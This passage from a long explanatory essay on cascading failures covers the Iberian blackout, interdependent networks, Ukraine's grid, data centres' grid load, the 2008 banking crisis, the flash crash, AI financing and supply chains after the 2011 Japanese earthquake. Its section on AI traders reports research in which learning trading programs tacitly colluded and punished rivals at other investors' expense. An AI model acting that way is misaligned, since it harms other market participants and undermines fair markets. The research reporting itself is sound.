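| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Load shedding, which could have saved Ohio in 2003, hastened the failure in Spain because the customers it cut off had also been absorbing reactive power. The Spanish grid was a clear case of a robust yet fragile system, because its automatic defences suited a shortage of power but worsened a problem of excess voltage.

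The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, though the government rejected the criticism (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The expert panel found that much more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe, despite the common claim that the grid had too little of it. Portugal required its renewable plants to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until the Spanish grid was already failing.

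The critics have a point about the pace of change. Bialek thinks that Spain expanded renewables without adapting its controls enough. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, says that renewable plants could have helped to control the voltage, but nobody required them to. The Spanish grid operator had already noticed this gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve new ones. In April 2026 the regulator opened an investigation into the operator and several power companies.

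### Losses and recovery

The figures below come mainly from the Task Force, Bialek, UKERC and Digital Substation, a trade publication.

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 50 million | 55 to 60 million |
| Demand lost | 61,800 MW | About 31,500 MW |
| Fastest phase | About 7 minutes | About 90 seconds |
| Restoration | Up to 4 days in parts of the US; rolling blackouts in Ontario for over a week | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
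| Estimated cost | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US | About €1.6 billion in Spain |

Spain's employers' federation, CEOE, estimated that the 2025 blackout cost the country about 0.1% of its annual output. Canada's output fell by 0.7% in August 2003.

Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power plants need outside electricity to start. Portugal had two plants that could start without it, but ENTSO-E (2025) reports that both failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Power from France and Morocco helped Spain restart its grid, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 the next day.

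Deaths are harder to count, because a blackout mostly kills indirectly. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 excess deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout, an increase of 28%. Possible reasons include lifts that stopped working, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Spain confirmed seven deaths from the 2025 blackout, but *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates about 160 more. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) estimates 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% confidence interval from −35 to 330. Its estimate for people aged 65 to 84 is more certain, at 94 excess deaths with an interval from 63 to 125.

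For all the harm they did, both events were outages rather than anything close to collapse.

### Could a much larger blackout happen?

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman studied about 15 years of North American records and found that blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. As a rough guide, a blackout ten times larger is at most about ten times rarer, so the few largest blackouts account for at least as much of the total loss as all the small ones.

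In their explanation, growing demand uses up spare capacity while engineers add capacity mainly in response to blackouts, which keeps the grid near the point where large cascades become possible. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) adds that engineering a grid to prevent small blackouts can increase the risk of large ones. A heavy tail in blackout sizes does not prove this explanation, because storms also vary greatly in size, and Carlson and Doyle's carefully designed forests have rare large fires for a different reason. The size of the grid also limits how far the tail can extend.

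The damage might also spread through other systems. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul, 2009) models two networks, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. A node works only while its partner in the other network works and it stays connected to the main cluster of its own network. Removing some nodes from one network disables their partners, which breaks up the second network and disables more nodes in the first, and so on.

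A single random network keeps a large connected cluster if its nodes average more than one link each. Two interdependent networks need an average of more than 2.445. With an average of four links per node, the single network holds together until random failures remove 75% of its nodes, but the pair fails at about 39%. The pair also fails abruptly, since about half of the nodes that escaped the initial failures still work just before the threshold and almost none do just after it. Hubs with many links protect a single network against random failures but make the pair more vulnerable.

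However, the model leaves out how electricity flows. A lost line can overload another one far away, and a power station can keep running outside the largest cluster. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared measures based only on a network's connections with blackout sizes from a model of power flow. They found that the two were only mildly correlated for individual simulations and concluded that the simpler measures can mislead.

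In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested how coupling between power and communications networks affects the risk of cascading failure. In the simple model, the grid was safest with no coupling. In most of their more realistic models, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because communications help operators contain a failure. Coupling made the grid more vulnerable in an extreme case where losing communications immediately disabled power equipment.

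The 2003 blackout fits Korkali and colleagues' account better than Buldyrev's. FirstEnergy's software fault took away the operators' chance to respond, though it did not itself switch off any lines. The danger of connecting two systems therefore depends a great deal on what happens when the connection breaks. Operators who know their alarms have failed can, for example, post staff at substations and listen to neighbouring control rooms.

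### Ukraine's grid under attack

Grids recover quickly from most blackouts because relays disconnect equipment before it burns out. Ukraine's grid has faced a harder test since October 2022, as Russia has repeatedly attacked its power stations and substations with missiles and drones. By 2024, Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage and occupation, according to the International Energy Agency.

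Ukraine's grid has failed on a huge scale but has recovered. On 23 November 2022 an attack blacked out most of the country and disconnected all its nuclear plants. Operators reconnected the plants under Ukrainian control within about two days. Since then they have relied on planned cuts, which share out the shortage and prevent it from causing an uncontrolled cascade of failures. Repair crews have repeatedly replaced transformers, and hospitals, shops and households have bought generators and batteries, substitutes that a model with fixed connections would leave out.

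The damage has still accumulated. In January 2026 an attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating, and the mayor urged residents who could to leave the city temporarily. Ukraine has also had help that would not be available in a worldwide shock. It joined the European grid in March 2022, which lets it import power, and other countries have sent equipment. Demand for power has fallen too, because millions of people have left and many factories have closed. So Ukraine is strong evidence that a society can keep working through years of damage to its grid, as long as its neighbours' grids are intact.

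### Data centres as a strain on the grid

AI is now straining grids in peacetime, partly because data centres use so much electricity. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, had contracts covering 40,000 MW of data-centre demand by December 2024, up 88% since July, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. The record demand in its zone, from all customers together, is about 25,200 MW. Some of those data centres may never open, but demand that grows faster than supply uses up the spare capacity a grid needs on a hot day or when a power station fails. PJM runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states. Its December 2025 auction to secure supply for 2027–28 fell about 6,600 MW short of its reliability target.

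Data centres can also disconnect from the grid all at once. To protect the computers, their backup systems switch to batteries and generators when the voltage dips. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips. Power Magazine reports that none lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared. The loss involved about 60 connection points, according to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards.

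Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip. Some backup systems count disturbances, and after several in quick succession they stay off the grid until someone switches them back by hand. This was a common-mode failure because systems with similar settings reacted to the same dips.

Losing demand can harm a grid because it leaves too much generation and lightly loaded lines, so both frequency and voltage rise. According to NERC, as reported in Modern Power Systems, planners had prepared for large losses of generation, not of demand. The grid coped with the loss in 2024. Frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage.

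A much larger case followed on 22 July 2026, described in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Dominion's preliminary finding is that badly tightened bolts caused a joint to overheat and a wire to pull loose. About 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power, nearly 4% of PJM's total and 22% of the demand in Dominion's zone. This time the losses also cascaded. The first loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect from the grid about a minute later.

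PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, against a limit of 30, and the data centres returned within half an hour. The grid withstood a loss two and a half times as large as the one in 2024 without a blackout. But the feedback resembled Spain's, since lost load raised the voltage and high voltage disconnected more equipment. In Virginia, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and equipment that had been raising the voltage switched off automatically. A larger loss on a mild day, with fewer generators running, would be harder to manage.

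Regulators have started to respond. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency, and by November the operator had drafted rules on staying connected through voltage dips. In 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US transmission grid, told NERC to submit standards for large computing sites by 31 December. NERC's draft rules would require anyone who owns or operates a site of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines to register. The first standards should require grid companies to set connection requirements and specify the data they need about how sites behave during a fault.

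These first standards will not specify how deep or long a voltage dip a data centre must withstand. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. Until then, in much of the United States, the decision is largely up to data-centre owners and the makers of their backup equipment, who have good reason to protect the computers first.

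## The 2008 banking crisis and the 2010 flash crash

Banks, like data centres, can put a whole system at risk by protecting themselves. A bank that fears losses sells assets and stops lending to other banks. This makes it safer, but it lowers the value of the other banks' assets and makes it harder for them to borrow. In 2008 such reactions helped turn losses on American mortgages into a worldwide recession.

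### Three ways for losses to spread

A bank's main buffer is its capital, the difference between what it owns and what it owes. In this example it is only 4% of the bank's assets:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loans to other banks | 20 |
| Mortgages and other outside assets | 80 |
| Debts to depositors and other banks | 96 |
| Capital (20 + 80 − 96) | 4 |

Losses can reach this bank in three ways:

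- Another bank defaults. If the bank has lent 5 to each of four others and one repays nothing, it loses 5 and fails. If it has lent 2 to each of ten, it loses 2 and survives.
- Other banks sell in a hurry. Forced sales push down the price of mortgages, and a fall of 5% costs the bank 4, its whole buffer, even if it has never dealt with the sellers.
- Lenders withdraw funding. Banks borrow much of their money for days or weeks at a time. If lenders refuse to renew, the bank has to sell assets cheaply or call in its own loans, which passes the problem on. Even a bank with enough capital can fail this way.

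In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and Robert May, the ecologist who derived the stability condition, argue that default is probably the least dangerous of the three. A failed bank's creditors share its losses, so the damage to each gets smaller as it spreads. The damage from falling prices and withdrawn funding does not shrink in this way, and prices fall further as more banks fail.

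### When links protect and when they spread losses

The economists Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks with the proportions in the table, linked at random by loans. In each run they wiped out one bank's outside assets and assumed that a failed bank repaid nothing to other banks. They counted a run as contagion if more than 5% of the banks failed.

In the simulations in Gai and Kapadia's 2008 draft, contagion was most likely, at about 80%, when banks had lent to three or four others on average. With more than eight links per bank, it occurred in at most five of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, call this a robust-yet-fragile tendency. They add that the financial system's survival of fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future.

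A bank that has lent 2.5 to each of eight others can absorb one default but not two. Contagion therefore must start among the few banks that have lent to only a handful of others, and it can spread widely only if the branching number R among these vulnerable banks is above 1. More links make vulnerable banks rarer, so contagion rarely starts. If it does spread, though, well-connected banks soon have two or more failed borrowers and fail too.

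Gai and Kapadia also modeled failed banks selling their outside assets, with the price falling 10% if they sold a tenth of the system's total. By that formula, sales by about one bank in twenty would wipe out the capital of all the others. Adding these sales barely changed the main results, because contagion already spread widely without them.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that the safest pattern of lending between banks depends on the size of the shock. Suppose each of *n* banks has an amount *s* to spare after paying its depositors, so that together they have *ns*. If one bank suffers a loss smaller than *ns*, the safest network is one in which every bank has lent equally to every other. If the loss is larger than *ns*, and the banks have lent each other enough, that network becomes one of the most dangerous, and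 a system of weakly linked groups is safer.

For example, take ten banks with 4 to spare each, or 40 in all:

| Loss at one bank | Failures if all ten are linked | Failures in two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |

If the first bank loses 30, it fails and passes on 26, which costs each of the other nine about 3. If it loses 50, it passes on 46, or about 5 each, which is more than they can absorb. The separate groups do worse when the loss is 30, because only four banks share what is passed on, but they save half the system when the loss is 50.

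Banks have little reason to choose the safer arrangement. In a 2013 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues showed that banks may consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effect on everyone else. Manheim's point about resilience as a public good also applies to lending.

### Ecology and bank regulation

Haldane and May were most concerned that banks had become too similar. Before the crisis, banks tried to reduce risk by diversifying, but they bought much the same assets, relied on the same kinds of funding and used the same models to measure risk.

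An example with five banks and five unrelated types of asset illustrates their argument. Each type has a one in ten chance of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different type, all five banks fail together once in 100,000 cases. If every bank holds a fifth of each type, Haldane and May's formula gives each bank only about a one in 3,800 chance of failing, but if one fails, they all do. Each bank is much safer, but the whole system is about 26 times more likely to collapse.

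The example leaves out an advantage of banks being alike, which is that far fewer of them fail on average. Whether diversity is better therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose every bank at once than to lose them one at a time. It is probably much worse, because the surviving banks normally take over a failed bank's customers.

Haldane and May argued that big banks with many connections resemble the "super-spreaders" of an epidemic, so they should hold more capital in proportion to the danger they pose to others. They also argued that all banks should build up buffers in booms and draw on them in recessions, and that regulators should consider splitting banks up, much as foresters use firebreaks. Regulators have since required about thirty of the world's largest banks to hold extra capital.

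The physicist Neil Johnson objected in Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* that nobody should base policy on such simple models without rigorous statistical testing. He compared doing so to scaling up a paper plane to the size of an airliner. This is a fair criticism of the exact thresholds, but the case for larger buffers does not depend on them.

### What mattered in 2008

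A more specific objection is that the network of loans between banks played only a small part in 2008. The crisis began as a common-mode failure. American house prices fell, and banks in many countries held securities backed by the same sort of mortgage. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. The next day a money-market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund, which held about $62 billion, announced that its $785 million of Lehman debt was worthless. The loss was little more than 1% of the fund, but the run that followed did far more damage than the default. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within days, and the banks and companies that had been borrowing from those funds suddenly struggled to borrow.

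Studies from before the crisis also suggest that loans between banks were not the main danger. Gai and Kapadia cite simulations based on actual or estimated lending that found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, though somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) examines whether networks of interbank loans matter and how they interact with contagion between banks that hold the same assets.

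But governments prevented some of the defaults that would have tested the network. The insurer AIG had promised to compensate many large banks if their mortgage securities lost value. When it could not pay, the US government committed up to $182 billion to support it. If AIG had failed, direct losses might have looked much more important. The objection is probably right about how the crisis started and why it moved so fast, but we cannot tell from the record how far defaults would have spread without help.

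The losses were still enormous. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2010 that banks would write off about $2.3 trillion between 2007 and 2010. US output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10%.

The rescue was on a similar scale. The US Congress authorised $700 billion, of which the Treasury spent about $440 billion and recovered most of it. The Treasury also guaranteed money-market funds, which slowed the run. The Federal Reserve more than doubled its balance sheet to over $2 trillion by the end of 2008. British support peaked at more than £1 trillion, mostly in guarantees rather than cash.

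Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve, later told investigators that 12 of the 13 most important US financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2015 that without the rescue, the stimulus and the Federal Reserve's other measures, US output would have fallen by almost 14% and unemployment would have reached nearly 16%. These estimates are rough because they come from a model fitted to calmer times. The economist John Taylor argued that confused intervention had itself caused much of the panic.

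Iceland's three main banks, with assets about ten times the country's annual output, failed within a week in October 2008, and the state could not afford to save them. The government moved domestic deposits into new banks and left foreign creditors with most of the losses. Output fell by about a tenth, but Icelanders could still use their bank cards. The Great Depression was worse. About 9,000 American banks failed in the 1930s, and US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

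Greece had the deepest slump of any rich country after 2008. Its output fell by about a quarter and stayed far below its old level for more than a decade. Judged by output alone, its economy broke down, although food, power and public order held up much better than incomes. Without rescues in 2008, several more countries could have ended up in that position. A collapse would have required something else as well, such as war or the failure of governments.

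### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can do damage in minutes similar to what banks did over weeks as they brought each other down. The flash crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The main account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written by the US futures regulator, the CFTC, and the US stock market regulator, the SEC.

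| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | With markets already nervous, a mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 to 14:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 14:45:28 | Buy orders fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then starts to recover |
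| 14:40 to 15:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40 |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the fall |

Every minute, the selling program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Its designers had mistakenly treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 9%, that much trading would lead the program to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts.

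In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts involved, to study how these traders behaved. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts that made up about a third of trading volume in the three days before the crash. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Heavy trading made the market look deep, but these traders could absorb only a small fraction of an order for 75,000 contracts.

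The high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on earlier days. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, when prices were falling fast, but Kirilenko and colleagues found no sign that they had changed strategy. Their ordinary behaviour was enough to worsen the fall once somebody sold too much, too quickly. Arbitrageurs then spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares.

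During the five-second pause in E-mini trading, traders could still place or cancel orders, but no trades took place, so falling prices could not trigger more sales. Buyers had time to appear before an auction set the new price. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told regulators that the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept dropping steeply. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the difference between the two markets is good evidence that it helped.

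US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but experts disagree about whether those orders contributed much to the flash crash.

Regulators responded by adding automatic pauses for individual shares, but these can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015, more than 1,200 pauses made it hard to value many funds because some of the shares they held were not trading. The flash crash itself was an outage that lasted about half an hour. Exchanges undid some of the damage by cancelling the most absurd trades, which is not possible with physical damage such as a burnt-out transformer.

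### Do AI traders herd or collude?

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Newer ones can learn strategies or reason about the news, so they might imitate each other or cooperate at other traders' expense.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether large language models copy other traders. They used a task that other researchers had given to finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another and can see earlier trades. In the basic version, the price already reflects those trades, so a trader should follow the clue rather than copy others. The professionals acted rationally about half the time, and the AI models did so between about 60% and more than 95% of the time, depending on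 the version of the test. Instructions to maximise profit could also lead the models to herd in settings where following others was profitable.

This is reassuring about panic and fashion, but each model in the experiment had its own clue. A likelier danger is that real traders who use the same AI model to read the same news could all reach the same conclusion without copying anyone. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language models trade with each other in a simulated stock market. The models stuck closely to the strategies in their instructions, even when those strategies lost money. Similar instructions could therefore make many traders sell at once, a new form of the problem of sameness that Haldane and May described.

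The main evidence on collusion comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. They simulated a market in which a few informed trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they earned more than they would have under competition. In markets with little random trading, they learned to trade cautiously and to punish a rival whose aggressive trading moved the price. In markets with more random trading, they reached a similar result by mistake, because they stopped trying good strategies that had lost money through bad luck.

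Collusion of this kind mainly costs other investors money. It also affects stability, because cautious traders leave fewer orders in the market to absorb a sudden sale. It is uncertain whether real trading firms' programs behave this way, since they face many more competitors and their owners change them often.

### The AI boom as a financial exposure

AI also creates financial risk because investors and lenders have put money into it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) estimated that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that outside finance, mostly debt, would cover about half.

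The borrowing has since grown quickly. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank estimates these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

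Off-balance-sheet commitments are hard to assess. Typically, a separate company borrows money to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler promises to rent it or to cover some of the losses. The debt does not appear in the hyperscaler's accounts, but the hyperscaler is bound by its promise for years, even if demand for AI turns out lower than expected.

Some of the financing is also circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the developer. If the developer does worse than expected, the chip maker loses a customer and the value of its investment at the same time. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the most important users of its chips. Such deals can be reasonable for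 both sides, but they tie together companies whose shares an investor might have bought to spread risk.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that this was making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It also found that the British financial system had been resilient, and that recent market swings had caused only limited trouble elsewhere.

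Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November, after US elections that investors thought would slow the building of data centres. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%. Later in the month, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in a week, though prices then partly recovered. Markets absorbed these losses, which is encouraging, but Gai and Kapadia's warning about past resilience also applies here.

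### What a sharp fall would do

The effect of a crash depends greatly on who has borrowed against the falling asset. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the US recession was mild because most of the losses fell on shareholders who could bear them. Falling house prices did far more harm in 2008, when the losses reached banks that had little capital and relied on short-term funding.

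The AI boom lies between the two. The fall on 5 November implies that Nasdaq companies were worth about $45 trillion. If their value halved, shareholders would lose more than $22 trillion. Economists often estimate that people cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar they lose in shares. At that rate, spending would fall by almost $700 billion a year, or around 2% of US output. Foreigners own some of the shares, so the effect on the United States would be somewhat smaller. But spending on data centres would also fall, and together these cuts could easily cause a recession.

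The debt looks manageable by itself. If lenders and hyperscalers lost a quarter of the $4 trillion, the loss would be less than half of what banks wrote off after 2007. Insurers and pension funds, which hold many corporate bonds, are much less exposed to sudden withdrawals than Lehman was. A sharp fall would therefore most plausibly rank as a crisis on the four-step scale, with only a small loss of essential functions.

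A fall in share prices could do more damage if the losses forced investors to sell other assets. Hedge funds that borrow to buy shares often borrow to buy government bonds too. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that borrowing in stock markets had risen significantly by July. The Bank of England warned in November that if share prices fell far enough, investors might have to sell government bonds as well. At the same time, banks could lose money on loans to workers who had lost their jobs to AI, or suffer an outage like the one at JPMorgan Chase in November 2026.

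Governments would also have less room to respond than in 2008. Their debts have grown relative to output, and in several rich countries the interest rates on new borrowing are close to their highest in two decades. A government that had to borrow heavily for a rescue would be selling bonds just as hedge funds were selling theirs. Central banks could buy the bonds, as the Bank of England did in 2022 when pension funds had to sell quickly, but such purchases are harder to justify when inflation is already a concern.

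## Supply chains after the 2011 Japanese earthquake and the 2026 closure of Hormuz

Central banks can create money within hours, but not microchips or diesel. A factory that loses a supplier has to use its stocks, find another source or stop production. The March 2011 earthquake struck a region that produced less than a twentieth of Japan's output, yet carmakers on other continents ran short of materials. In 2026 war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil, but the world economy slowed only a little. The size of the two shocks does not explain why their effects differed.

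### How losses spread from north-east Japan

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 killed almost 20,000 people and caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Industrial production in the four worst-hit prefectures fell by more than 40%. These prefectures made up only 4.6% of Japan's economy, and their growth over the following year was 2.2 percentage points lower than the year before. That slowdown alone would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 percentage points.

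In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) measured how far the losses spread beyond the region. They mapped who had traded with whom before the earthquake, using the names of suppliers and customers that a credit-reporting agency had collected from about 750,000 Japanese firms. They then counted how many links separated each firm from the nearest one in the disaster area. Leaving out firms based in the four prefectures, they compared firms one to four links away with those at least five links away, allowing for differences between industries and regions. The table gives the shortfall in sales growth over the following year, in percentage points.

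| Links from a disaster-area firm | Firms that buy from it, directly or indirectly | Firms that sell to it, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Customers suffered because parts did not arrive, and suppliers suffered because orders stopped. The effect on each firm shrank slowly with distance along the supply chain, and the average firm had between five and six customers, so the number of affected firms could grow at each step.

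The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The groups had grown at similar rates in the year before the earthquake. Power cuts did not explain the effect, because the same pattern appeared in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency from the east's and kept its normal supply. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the real trading links with random ones. However, their data gave only the location of each firm's headquarters, so some firms that seemed far from the disaster area may have had damaged factories there. Among firms with a single plant, the direct effects were smaller, at 2.3 points for both customers and suppliers.

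Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without trade between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the loss would have been 0.21 points, so supply links more than doubled the damage. This was a serious loss for an economy that had been growing by only 0.6% a year on average, but the disruption faded. National industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011 and returned to its earlier growth rate within a year. The damage also depends on where a shock hits. For an earthquake in the Tokai region, the centre of Japanese manufacturing, the model puts the chance of losses that could reach 2.17 points at more than one in ten over 30 years.

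### One pigment and one chip

The German company Merck made Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter, at only one factory, in Onahama, near the Fukushima nuclear plant. When the factory closed, Ford, Chrysler, Toyota and several other carmakers discovered that they all relied on it for paint. Ford stopped taking orders for some models in a colour called tuxedo black. The pigment became a famous example of hidden dependence, but the shortage did little damage because buyers who cannot get glittering black will usually accept plain black. Production restarted in May.

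Damage to a chip factory north of Tokyo caused much more trouble. Its owner, Renesas, supplied about 40% of the world's car microcontrollers, the small chips that run engines and brakes. Carmakers cannot easily switch to a different chip, because their software is written for the original and they would have to repeat months of safety tests. Toyota's production in Japan in April 2011 was 78% lower than a year earlier, partly because it lacked such parts. Carmakers sent their own engineers to help repair the factory, which resumed production in June.

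When Toyota traced its supply chains, it found that many of its suppliers bought from the same firms further up, the pattern that Manheim describes. Buying from several suppliers had therefore spread its risk less than it had thought. It asked suppliers to hold up to several months' stock of important chips. When a chip shortage hit the car industry at the start of 2021, Toyota kept its factories running for months while rivals closed theirs. But the shortage outlasted the stock, and Toyota had to cut production deeply that September.

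### Why a supply network might break suddenly

Losses in Japan faded with distance, but in some models they may not fade. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2022), by Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc, models firms that need several specialised inputs. Each firm has a few possible suppliers for each input, those suppliers need specialised inputs of their own, and so on through many tiers.

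Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. A link between a firm and a supplier works with probability *x*, and a firm is able to produce with probability *ρ*. A given supplier then delivers with probability *xρ*, because both the supplier and the link have to work. An input is missing only if both of its suppliers fail, and the firm needs both inputs, so

ρ = (1 − (1 − xρ)²)²

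Solving this for different values of *x* gives an abrupt result:

| Chance that a link works | Share of firms able to produce |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 86% | 90% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 84% | 0% |

The threshold is about 84.4%. Below it, failures at each tier cause more failures at the next until no firm can produce. If each firm needed only one input, output would decline gradually and reach zero at 50%. The sudden collapse therefore comes from needing several inputs at once, as complicated products typically do.

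Firms can make their links more reliable, for example by working more closely with suppliers, but this costs money and much of the benefit goes to firms further along the chain. Elliott, Golub and Leduc find that very productive economies invest enough to stay clear of the threshold, while moderately productive ones can settle exactly on it. A small problem that affects every link, such as a credit squeeze or worse delays at ports, can bring down an economy at the threshold, though the failure of one firm does not.

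The sudden breakdown occurs only in very long chains, however. If each link works 84% of the time and raw materials are secure, 87% of firms can still produce after five tiers. Firms in the model also hold no stocks and cannot look for new suppliers after a disruption. Both matter a great deal in practice, so the model is better evidence that a sudden breakdown is possible than that any real economy is close to one.

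Stocks can shorten or stop a delay as it passes down a supply chain. For example, if a factory that supplies a chain of five firms closes for 30 days, and each firm holds five days' stock of what it buys, each firm's stock takes five days off the delay and the last firm loses only five days of production. If managers cut the stocks to two days each, the last firm loses 20 days.

José Moran, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and colleagues studied this problem with the time-buffer model described earlier. They argue that competition pushes managers towards the critical buffer size, since any slack above it looks like waste. Bouchaud compares this process to a growing sandpile. As grains fall, the pile gets steeper and the branching number R slowly rises. Once R exceeds 1, a single rolling grain may set off a landslide that flattens the pile, and the process starts again.

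In this version of the model, the pile typically overshoots the threshold by an amount proportional to the square root of the ratio between the speed at which R rises and the frequency of small disturbances. If managers trim stocks four times as fast, or if small disturbances come a quarter as often, the system goes about twice as far past the threshold before it fails. Quiet years are therefore risky, for much the same reason that Manheim worries about rare failures. Such a system also has more system-wide failures than the number of small and medium ones would suggest.

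The Japanese evidence does not fit a network at its critical point, because the losses shrank with each link. Even so, Bouchaud sensibly concludes from the model that people who run or regulate a system should make resilience an explicit goal, alongside efficiency. This will matter more as firms let AI manage their inventories. Software told to minimise storage costs could find in a month savings that would have taken managers ten years, and cut the spare stock just as quickly.

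### The arithmetic of substitution

*Substitution* means replacing a missing input with another input, supplier or method. Suppose an economy loses 10% of an input that makes up 4% of its costs. If firms can use substitutes and give up only the input's least valuable uses, output falls by about 0.4% (10% of 4%). If every product needs a fixed amount of the input, output falls by the full 10%.

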